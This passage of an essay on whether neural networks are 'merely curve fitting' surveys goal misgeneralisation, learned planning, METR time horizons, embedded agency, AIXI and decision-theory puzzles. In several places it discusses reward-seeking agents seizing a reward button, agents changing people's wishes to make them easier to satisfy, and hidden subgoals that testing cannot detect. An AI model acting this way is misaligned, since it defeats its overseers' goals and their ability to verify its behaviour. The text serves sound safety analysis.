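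Davis could fairly cite this result to support his view that we should look at the data before blaming the loss. It also supports Yudkowsky's warning, because the agent stayed competent while doing something its designers did not want. But it doesn't show that the agent searched for ways to reach the right-hand edge, because a habit of moving right and jumping at obstacles would look much the same.

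*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes an agent's target states, which its learned policy leads it to pursue, from its success metric, which is the output of the reward function. For a person eating ice cream, the ice cream is the target and the biological reward signal is the metric. In CoinRun, the metric was the reward for the coin, but the target turned out to be the end of the level.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect the metric itself to become the target. He imagines a robot that has been rewarded for picking up rubbish and then learns that pressing a button triggers the reward directly. The robot can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more in future. But its training has reinforced thoughts about rubbish, not reward, so this prediction gives it no reason to press. The commenter who defended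 the behavioural definition of utility thought Turner and Davis had overstated a similar point. Although a reward has a different mathematical form from a goal, engineers turn the reward into a loss, and perfect training would make the network optimal for that loss on the training distribution.

Turner's argument depends on the robot having no experience of the button. If it had pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would have reinforced that action. His argument also doesn't cover a system that explicitly searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Such a system would find the button for the same reason Davis's bank-account system would find theft.

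### Taking one's own actions for evidence

Engineers can train a network without rewards to predict what a skilled person does next, then run it as an agent by having it carry out its own predictions. Pedro Ortega and colleagues describe a flaw in this plan in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). The system can mistake its own actions for evidence about its situation, an error they call a delusion.

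Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. An expert who knows where it is points to that box, then bets $100 that the prize is there. A network trained on thousands of these games will correctly predict that the expert is equally likely to point left or right. It will also learn that the prize is always in the box the expert points to, and that the expert always bets.

Now the network plays for itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a side at random, say "left". That choice becomes part of the history it uses to predict what comes next. In all the records, "left" meant that the prize was on the left, so the network assigns a probability of 1 to finding it there. It bets $100 on this prediction and loses half the time.

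The problem remains even if the records contain errors. Suppose the expert points several times before anyone opens a box, each time with an independent 90% chance of pointing to the correct one. After the network has pointed left once, its probability that the prize is on the left is 90%. It will therefore probably point left again, which raises the probability to 98.8%. Pointing left a third time raises it to 99.9%, although the network has still learned nothing about the boxes.

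In the notation that Pearl introduced for interventions, the network has used P(prize left | pointed left), which is right for the expert's games. When the network does the pointing, it should use P(prize left | do(point left)), which is still one half. If θ is the position of the prize, a is the action and o is what the player then sees, the two ways of updating are:

- Treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | a, θ)
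- Treating the action as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | a, θ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that someone who knew θ would have acted this way, because the player who acted didn't know θ. The player still learns from what it sees. If it opens the left box and finds nothing, it can be sure the prize is on the right.

*Shaking the foundations* proposes treating each action as an intervention once the system has generated it. This requires a causal model, and the paper shows how training can supply what the system needs. The learner is trained to predict observations in the ordinary way, from what actually happened, but for actions it gets what the paper calls a counterfactual signal, which shows what the expert would have done in its place. In the box game, the learner points left without knowing which box is correct,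 and the expert then names the correct one. Over many games in which the learner points left, the expert names left half the time and right half the time, so the learner finds out that its own pointing carries no information about the correct box.

So the delusion is a fault in how the engineers trained and ran the predictor, and more curve fitting can correct it. It arises only if the expert knew something hidden from the imitator that affected both the actions and the observations. An imitator copying a chess player has little trouble of this kind, because both see the same board. Ortega and colleagues think the delusion may not matter much in many practical areas.

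Ordinary text is a harder case because writers usually know more than they put on the page. A doctor who writes "the fracture" has normally seen an X-ray. A language model imitating the doctor's letters might write "the fracture" by chance, then continue as though someone had found a fracture. Reinforcement learning can help because the model trains on histories that contain its own guesses and gets low scores when those guesses turn out badly.

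### Look-ahead inside trained networks

The claim that training can produce a network that looks ahead was mostly speculation in 2019. Researchers have since tested it by examining networks' internal calculations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The researchers removed the program's hand-written search, leaving only the network, which takes a position and returns a move in a single pass.

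The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test which squares mattered. They used puzzles in which one sequence of three moves was clearly best: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They replaced the numbers for a single square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this worsened the network's choice of first move. Partway through the calculation, the square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. They also found parts of the network that carried information from that square back to the square of the first move. A simple probe identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best sequence.

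The replacements matter more than the probe because they show that the network uses information about the later move to choose the earlier one. Rules of thumb about the current board would not obviously need to do that. But looking ahead along one good line is less than a full search, which compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about moves up to seven ahead and considers alternative sequences. How far ahead it looked varied greatly between positions.

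Leela's network learned from games in which the hand-written search chose the moves, so it was partly learning to predict the results of looking ahead. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that an outside search would reduce the need for one inside the network, but here the network seems to have learned to do some of the outside search itself. If so, at least one of the components that Gallagher compares to the wheels of a car does part of the whole system's work.

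A network that never saw the results of a search provides cleaner evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that had learned Sokoban from rewards alone. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would later move across it and which way it would push a box. Together these predictions formed a plan, which the agent extended and revised over successive steps of calculation. When the researchers altered the plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to calculate before moving, as we would expect if it was planning.

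Planning has a less obvious use for language models, which train on text that already exists. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming poem whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit", and internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The training loss scored each token separately, but a good prediction for the middle of a line depends on how the line will end.

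All of these cases are narrow, and researchers chose them because planning would be easy to recognise there. They prove that gradient descent can produce look-ahead, so the claim that a fitted function cannot plan is false. They don't show how common look-ahead is. The heuristics that language models use for arithmetic show that a network can do well on many inputs without any general procedure.

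### Tasks that take people hours

We can also judge a system by how well it performs long tasks, whatever happens inside it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer.

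| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR's January table shows the horizon doubling about every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

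METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so the last row of the table is little more than a lower limit. The horizon measures the time a task takes humans, not the time the model spends working on its own. A success rate of one half would be unacceptable in most jobs, and METR's 2025 study found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long.

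Even with these reservations, the trend is hard to explain if the systems merely repeat stored sequences of actions. A software task that takes a person five hours usually involves attempts that fail. The system has to notice an error message, work out what went wrong and try something else while keeping to its original purpose, which is the kind of adjustment the driver makes and the toy car does not.

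The results fit part of Davis's prediction. People built these agents deliberately, with a fitted network in a loop, and someone gives each agent its goal in a prompt. But the division of labour differs from AlphaGo's. No programmer wrote the procedure that breaks the task into steps or decides when to abandon an approach. The network does both through its outputs, often in a chain of thought, and it learned how by fitting.

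### Where a goal might be stored

A system can behave as if it had a goal without representing one anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" depends only on behaviour. We treat something as an agent if assuming that it has beliefs and desires lets us reliably predict what it will do. This is often sensible, as when a person playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its parameters.

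But such predictions rest on behaviour we have already seen. Anyone who watched the CoinRun agent in training would have predicted its moves perfectly by assuming it wanted the coin. To know that assumption would fail when the coin was moved, they would have needed to know something about how the agent chose its moves, or at least to have tested it with the coin in other places.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for that kind of information in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Their network guided a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which had always been near the top right corner in training. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, or groups of internal numbers laid out like a map, that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing these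 numbers, they could often send the mouse to a square of their choice.

The mouse's network therefore represented one of its targets in a way that researchers could find and partly control, and the mouse's behaviour depended on that representation. This is stronger evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's run to the right. It doesn't establish that the network was an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because nobody showed that it compared possible routes by how well they served an objective. The network also had more than one target, and which one it pursued depended on the maze, so it may not have had a single goal.

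## Whether an agent inside the world can be described as a function

The mouse in the maze never had to model the computer that ran it, and nothing in the maze could change its network's parameters. When we describe an agent as a function from its history to its actions, as with the number-guessing player, we assume this kind of separation, with fixed input and output channels and a learner outside the thing it learns about.

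A household robot is not separate from its environment. Its processor can overheat, its owner may change its software because of something it did, and it has to model a room that it is in. The robot is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. If such an agent can't be described as a function, the first premise of the case for curve fitting is false, and the number of functions a network can approximate hardly matters.

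In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to contrast an agent outside its world with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is too small to store an accurate model of that world, her own decision is one of the facts about it, and she is made of the same materials as everything else in it.

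### AIXI and the gap in its hypotheses

The best-developed theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is an idealised agent that combines prediction over all computable environments with planning. It chooses its action at step k by the formula

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

where W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The terms mean the following:

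- At each step up to the last one, m, the agent takes an action a and gets back an observation o and a reward r.
- U is a universal computer, and each program q is a possible world. Given the agent's actions, q produces observations and rewards.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple worlds count for more. W adds up the weights of all the programs that fit a given history.
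- Each Σ adds up everything the world might do next, and each max picks the agent's best action at that step.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and two buttons to choose from, and only two programs fit the history so far. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the rewards are swapped. The programs' weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the first is four times as likely, and AIXI presses the left button.

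The actions in AIXI's formula are inputs to the program q, and no program produces them. Every hypothesis therefore describes how the world responds to the agent's actions, but not how the agent chooses them. Each later max also assumes that the agent will still choose the best action. AIXI could learn that its actions have no effect after a brick falls on it, but not that the brick has changed how it chooses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player.

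We can't fix this by adding a program that contains a copy of AIXI, because no such program exists. To find W, AIXI would have to compute what every program eventually outputs, which no computer can do in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that when two AIXI agents meet, neither has the true world among its hypotheses, so the theorem that guarantees accurate predictions in the long run no longer applies.

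### A world that does the opposite

A simple example shows why the problem goes deeper than AIXI. Suppose a predictor has to guess the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and always makes the same guess after the same history. A world that can run a copy of the predictor can work out the guess and produce the other digit. Here is what happens to a predictor that guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie:

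| Step | Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong every time, even though the sequence simply alternates. A predictor that detected the alternation would get this sequence right, but another world could produce the opposite of each of its guesses.

A world that does the opposite of what a predictor expects only has to run the predictor and reverse its answer, so if the predictor is a program, the world is too. So no computable predictor does well in every computable world. The predictor inside AIXI does, so it can't be computable, which is why AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses. A more powerful computer would not help. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions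 no ordinary program can settle. If the oracle's answers are deterministic, the best predictor for worlds that use it needs a stronger oracle, and the best predictor for worlds that use that one needs a stronger oracle still.

A coin flip does better than any deterministic predictor here. If the world's output doesn't depend on the result of the toss, the guess is right half the time on average. No predictor can guarantee more than that when the world's output can depend on the predictor's probabilities. For example, a predictor that guesses 1 with probability 0.7 will be right only 30% of the time if the world always produces 0.

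This limit applies to any deterministic procedure, whether or not it came from curve fitting. It would also apply to a person guessing which of two lamps will light, if a machine could predict the guess from a brain scan and light the other lamp. The person would then be wrong every time. In practice, people avoid this because nobody can predict them that well. A language model that draws its output at random can avoid it in a similar way, unless its opponent knows the random numbers.

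An agent can also control a world it can't predict in this sense. If it wants 1s, it can get them by guessing 0 every time. It may even know this will happen, since the world reacts only to the guess it announces.

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and deliberately build something else. People oppose most forecasts less deliberately, but their responses can still change the outcome. Suppose an app publishes the probability p that a motorway will be jammed, and some drivers then stay away, so that the true probability is 0.9 − 0.6p. A model fitted to data from before the app existed forecasts 0.9, and the true probability falls to 0.36. Engineers refit the model and it forecasts 0.36, which brings drivers back and raises the true probability to 0.68. Further rounds give 0.49 and then 0.61, approaching 0.5625,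 the only forecast that remains correct after drivers see it.

A consistent forecast exists whenever the true probability changes continuously with the published one. The contrary world has none, because its response jumps from one digit to the other as the forecast passes one half. Refitting can fail even when a consistent forecast exists. If drivers reacted much more strongly, each new forecast could overshoot by more than the last.

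### Choosing between five dollars and ten

Demski and Garrabrant group the difficulties of embedded agency into four problems, about decisions, world models, delegation to successors, and subsystems. They see all four as aspects of the same puzzle.

Alexei's decision is easy to define because his game is a function from button presses to scores, and he picks the press with the highest score. Emmy has no such function. If she knows her own program, she may also know what she is going to do, and then it is unclear how she should evaluate the alternatives. The usual definition of conditional probability, P(result given action) = P(result and action)/P(action), gives 0/0 for an action she is certain not to take.

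A stranger failure can occur when an agent reasons by logical proof. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and spends a long time looking for proofs of what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." The agent then goes wrong as follows:

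1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. S is then true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 counts as true because, in logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false.
3. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, if a logical system can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

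More time to think doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the proof. But this problem affects agents that act on proofs about themselves. A policy trained by trial and error would have taken each note many times and learned that the $10 is worth more.

Trial and error has its own weakness, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a job interview. An agent that occasionally acts at random to find out what happens applies for work as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. Stealing might benefit the agent as a rare random act, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and may overlook it. If the agent stole habitually, it wouldn't get the job. The agent can therefore learn from its experiments what happens when it steals unpredictably, but those results would mislead it about the consequences of stealing as a habit.

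In that example the interviewer responds to the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. A card game shows how much this can matter. Alice receives a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, but if she always does so, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses $1 whenever her card is high, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. The better policy therefore requires her to lose 25 cents when her card is low, even though she could lose nothing by showing it.

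Updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, recommends the action the agent would have committed to in advance, so it gets the card game right. But it assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

These examples are compatible with describing an agent as a function. Alice's policy is a function from cards to actions, and the game makes sense only if we treat it as one. The examples show that we can't always judge an action by its effects in the situation that actually occurred.

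### Models, successors and parts

An agent smaller than the world can't contain a complete model of it, especially one that includes the agent in full detail. This undermines the usual theory of learning by Bayes' rule, which starts from a list of possible worlds and gives more weight to those that predicted the evidence well. Most of its guarantees assume the true world is on the list, a condition called realizability.

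Without realizability, the learner still has one useful guarantee. If a predictor on its list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the learner's total loss (measured by the negative base-2 logarithm of its probabilities) will never exceed that predictor's by more than ten bits. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the learner's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may get causes and effects wrong.

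An embedded agent may also know the rules of its world without knowing everything that follows from them, just as a person can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires an agent to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. No computable set of probabilities can meet that requirement for a rich enough theory, so every real reasoner violates it.

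Delegation is a problem even for an agent that works alone, because its future self is a kind of successor. People planning a trip to a new city choose a route but not each step, and trust themselves to manage the details later. This trust has been surprisingly hard to build into formal agents. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts whatever that self will prove, it runs into inconsistency, again because of Löb's theorem. An agent that trusts its future self for no reason may put off a task forever, since it can always do it later.

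The successor also has to keep the original goal. AIXI searches for the highest reward, so it might well seize the kind of reward button that Turner's robot ignored. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should instead judge each predicted outcome by the goals it has now, so that a plan to tamper with those goals scores badly. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone still has to specify the goals, and that the agent could have a motive to change people's wishes into ones that are easier to satisfy.

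The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent when one of its parts pursues a different goal from the whole. The previous section described how training could produce such a part by accident. Demski and Garrabrant explain why testing can't always rule this out. Suppose we want a program that outputs only 1s, and we can't read its code. Among all the programs of a given length that eventually output a 0, one runs the longest before doing so. To be sure of our program just by watching it, we would have to watch for longer than that, and that time grows with program length faster than any computable function.

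Training selects networks by how they behave on examples, so this argument applies to curve fitting. But it limits how much we can learn from testing, not what training can produce. A fitted program may output 1s forever even if nobody could confirm it by watching. The same limit applies to evolution and job interviews, which also select by behaviour.

### Theories with the agent inside

Researchers have tried to build theories in which the agent is among its own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues explain why this is hard even with two players. Suppose each has a list of policies the other might follow and works out the best response to that list. If the first player's response isn't on the second player's list, we can add it. But that changes the second player's beliefs, and so perhaps its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. To stop the regress, we need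 lists that already contain the best responses to themselves. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each player must give the truth some probability from the start.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a solution that uses randomness. Their oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which avoids a contradiction. Consider a program that asks whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half,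 which is the case where random answers are allowed.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to define a class of worlds that can contain agents reasoning about that same class. They also showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can make successive guesses at the oracle's answers that eventually settle on the right ones, though it may never be able to tell that they have settled.

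Wyeth and Hutter examined a more direct idea, joint AIXI, which treats its own actions and the world's responses as a single sequence and predicts both with the same mixture of programs. They tested it on one of the simplest possible environments, one that copies the agent's last action. A person would notice this pattern almost immediately, but they proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never comes to assign reliably high probability to the copied digit.

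The failure depends on the probabilities for the next digit adding up to less than one, which can happen because some programs in the mixture stop producing output. If we rescale the probabilities to add up to one, for instance from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.25, the predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance. Their negative result also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI itself might never choose such a sequence. So they have shown a flaw in one obvious repair of AIXI, but not that an agent of this kind would behave badly.

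Kusum proves a stronger result for a predictor that uses a reflective oracle. If every second digit in a sequence repeats the one before it and nothing is known about the others, we can build a hypothesis that predicts the repeated digits by this rule and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. This hypothesis is always in the predictor's hypothesis class when the predictor uses a reflective oracle, but might not be under ordinary Solomonoff induction, the kind of prediction that AIXI uses. The predictor's total loss can then exceed that of the hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, which depends on how many bits it takes to describe the rule. If that amount were 50 bits, the predictor could give a repeated digit a probability of one half or less at most 50 times, however the other digits behaved.

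Meulemans and colleagues go furthest towards a theory of agents in a shared world. Their agent's hypotheses are whole "universes", programs that produce the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent is therefore uncertain about itself as well as its surroundings, and it can learn something about other agents from its own choices.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma played by two copies of the same program. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But if each copy expects the other to make the same choice with probability s, the expected score is 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) for defecting. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

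The agent here treats its own action as evidence, as the imitator did in the two-box game. That was a mistake for the imitator, but here the other copy runs the same program. Over many box games, the agent described by Meulemans and colleagues should learn to avoid the imitator's mistake, because its hypotheses include universes where its pointing carries no information.

But the agent can only correct beliefs that it tests. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy in any environment, some initial beliefs make that policy look best. An agent might believe that departing from its habits would show that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never depart from them, and so never find out that it was wrong. Such an agent resembles the one that took the $5 because of an absurd belief about the $10.

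Meulemans and colleagues also introduce a new kind of oracle, which answers questions about the agent's own universal predictor. This brings the theory closer to a real agent consulting one learned model, but every agent must start from the same prior beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With either kind of oracle, the agents are uncomputable and must share the same oracle, so their mutual understanding is partly built in. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the theory's benefit would remain. The theory also doesn't explain how an agent could safely change its own program or goals.

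### Which parts bear on curve fitting

Trained systems are already embedded in the world, and those that run in a loop or learn by reinforcement take in the effects of their own actions. Meulemans and colleagues compare their predictor to current models trained on mixed records of actions and observations. The resemblance is loose, since their agent updates exact probabilities over one continuous lifetime, whereas engineers fit networks by gradient descent to many separate batches of data. A transformer trained on data from interacting agents doesn't get caught in an endless loop of "I predict that you predict", because it returns an answer after a fixed amount of calculation, though that answer may be wrong, as a person's may be.

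Demski and Garrabrant worry that engineers who lack the right concepts won't be able to justify confidence in the AI systems they build. They don't claim that real systems will be bad at weighing alternatives. They observe that people take the $10 without difficulty, and that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding of these problems. Their worry is a serious one about safety, but it isn't a reason to think such systems can't be intelligent.

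Most of the objection therefore applies to particular theories. AIXI leaves itself out of the world it models because Hutter defined its hypotheses as programs that take actions as inputs. The agent that takes the $5 fails because it chooses actions based on proofs, and the ideal Bayesian learner loses its guarantees when the true hypothesis is not among those it considers. A neural network can work without all three assumptions, but it then lacks the guarantees they would have provided.

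An agent's behaviour can be described as a function as long as its hardware is working normally. If the agent changes its own parameters by a fixed rule as it learns, we can count that rule as part of the function. But if a brick damages its processor, its behaviour no longer depends only on what it has observed, and the original function no longer describes it. We would say the same of a person who had a stroke, and few people would conclude from this that human behaviour can't be described as a function while the brain is working normally.

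The objection counts against the idea that fitting a function once, to data collected beforehand, is always enough. The first motorway model was accurate until drivers saw its forecast. An agent that changes its surroundings must either get new data about its effects or have already learned to adjust as they appear. Curve fitting can work either way, as the refitted forecasts and the agents that learned to experiment show. It is less suited to actions that an agent can take only once. Meulemans and colleagues warn that exploring at random could disable an agent, and a disabled agent produces no more examples to learn from. People have the same problem and partly get around it by learning from other people's accidents, many of which are described in the text that language models are trained on.

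## Whether the word "merely" says anything

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a neural network is a fitted function, yet they reach opposite conclusions about what it can do. One reason is that people use "curve fitting" for four different claims:

- A trained network is a function with adjustable numbers in it.
- Engineers set those numbers by reducing a loss.
- The network has learned only which things tend to occur together, and nothing about what causes what.
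- The network works only on inputs that resemble its training examples or blends of them.

The claims about adjustable numbers and the loss are true by definition of any trained network, so we can't predict from them alone what a network will fail at. The claims about causes and familiar inputs are empirical, and they may be true of one network and false of another with the same design.

Freeborn and Davis use "curve fitting" to describe the form of the network and how engineers train it. Pearl meant in 2018 that such systems learn only associations, and his theorem supports this when the data include no interventions and no causal assumptions are made. Chollet means that they can handle only familiar patterns, which can be tested only by giving them unfamiliar ones.

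Arguments go wrong when they start from a claim that is true by definition and end with an empirical one. For example, engineers did fit Claude 3.5 Haiku to predict the next token, but it still planned its rhymes, so a critic would be wrong to conclude from that kind of fitting that a language model can't plan how a line of verse will end.

### LeCun's quarrel with language models

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is one of the best-known critics of language models. In May 2026 he suggested that they aren't intelligent, because someone shows intelligence by solving a new problem without having trained for it. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that he was relying on a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, for whom intelligence is what you do when you don't know. He had argued earlier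 that a machine needs something other than language models to learn as a child does, a step towards real intelligence.

But LeCun's own proposal also relies on fitted functions. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system made largely of neural networks trained by gradient descent. One network turns what the system observes into a list of numbers. Another predicts how that list would change after a given action, and the system chooses actions by comparing the predicted results. Because the loss measures errors in the predicted list rather than in every pixel, the networks can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. So LeCun disagrees with the makers of language models about what a network should predict, and from what data. He also co-wrote the paper showing that image networks almost never interpolate in the literal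 sense.

The Decoder set his remarks beside two others from the same month. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Google's annual conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning that an extremely rapid transformation by AI was close. He thinks general AI is possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models general AI, but that they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. A model's parameters normally don't change once people are using it, so learning from experience might well require more curve fitting. All three work on trained networks, and their disagreement has little to do with whether such networks are fitted functions.

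### Search, tools and rewards

It is also unclear how much of a modern system the label "curve fitting" covers. Bennett (2025), in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, divides the basic tools of AI into search and approximation. A search program builds a solution within given rules. To plan a route, for example, it can try every single turn, then every sequence of two turns, and so on until one reaches the destination. People can check its answers, but search is slow when there are many possibilities. Approximation works better on noisy data and suits current hardware, but is less reliable and needs far more examples. Bennett classes AlphaGo and OpenAI's o3 as hybrids, and expects general AI to combine several tools.

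A simple route planner and a calculator have no fitted parameters, so neither is curve fitting in any sense. When a language model sends a multiplication to a calculator, ordinary code does the arithmetic, although the model learned by fitting when to use one. "Curve fitting" describes a component of such a system, and we have to look at the whole system to see which part did the difficult work.

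The boundary isn't sharp, though. Bennett points out that we can in theory frame any problem, including learning, as search, because a program can go through hypotheses until it finds one that matches the data. Gradient descent is a search through possible parameter settings. "Merely search" would therefore describe a trained network about as accurately as "merely curve fitting" does, but it would give most people a very different idea of what the network might do.

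We can reasonably call reinforcement learning curve fitting, as long as we don't conclude that the system can only give back what people put in. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a maths problem and a checker accepts one. A simple method then adjusts the parameters to make the accepted solution more probable and the other three less probable. For the accepted solution, the calculation is much the same as if an engineer had added it to the training text. But the model wrote this solution itself, and perhaps nobody had written it before.

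### A piano is a set of hammers

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the name "redescription fallacy" to the common mistake of arguing that a system can't have a certain mental capacity simply because we can describe its workings in less abstract terms. One example is the claim that a language model can't reason because it only does linear algebra or predicts tokens. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

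They accept the argument when evidence shows that a system of the kind described can't have the capacity. Such evidence exists for Malach's linear predictor. A few lines of algebra show that it can't compute the parity of two bits in a single step because it only adds up weighted inputs, so the word "merely" is justified here. Nobody has a comparable proof about fitted functions in general.

Without such a proof, calling a system "merely" a fitted function still implies that no richer description of it is also true. The network that learned modular addition shows why we have to investigate this case by case. Early in training it had memorised its answers, and by the end it was adding angles on circles. It was a fitted function the whole time, with the same training pairs and nearly perfect scores on them at both stages, so someone who knew only that could not have said whether it would get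 new sums right.

A reader of Davis's essay took this to an extreme. With a suitable encoding, the reader joked, any AI is just an index into the digits of pi, and an ordinary whole number is obviously harmless. (The joke assumes that every finite string of digits appears somewhere in pi, which mathematicians expect but have not proved.)

Some dismissive descriptions are much more informative. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, whose designers had stored a suitable reply to anything a person might say to it. Its conversation would pass for an adult's, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, because it only looks up its replies. The description "it merely looks up stored replies" implies that the machine fails when it has no reply stored.

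Millière and Buckner propose assuming that a language model is a Blockhead, then seeing whether the evidence refutes this. Psychologists who study animals similarly try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting an animal with anything cleverer. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can recite their training text but can also combine patterns from it into something new.

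They want experiments to settle such questions because sweeping claims about networks have a poor record. Since the 1980s, critics have argued that networks are fundamentally unable to recombine familiar parts as people do in language. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (2020) still treated this as an unsolved problem. An English speaker who learns a new verb, "dax", understands "dax twice" at once, but the neural language models of the time could not reliably do the same.

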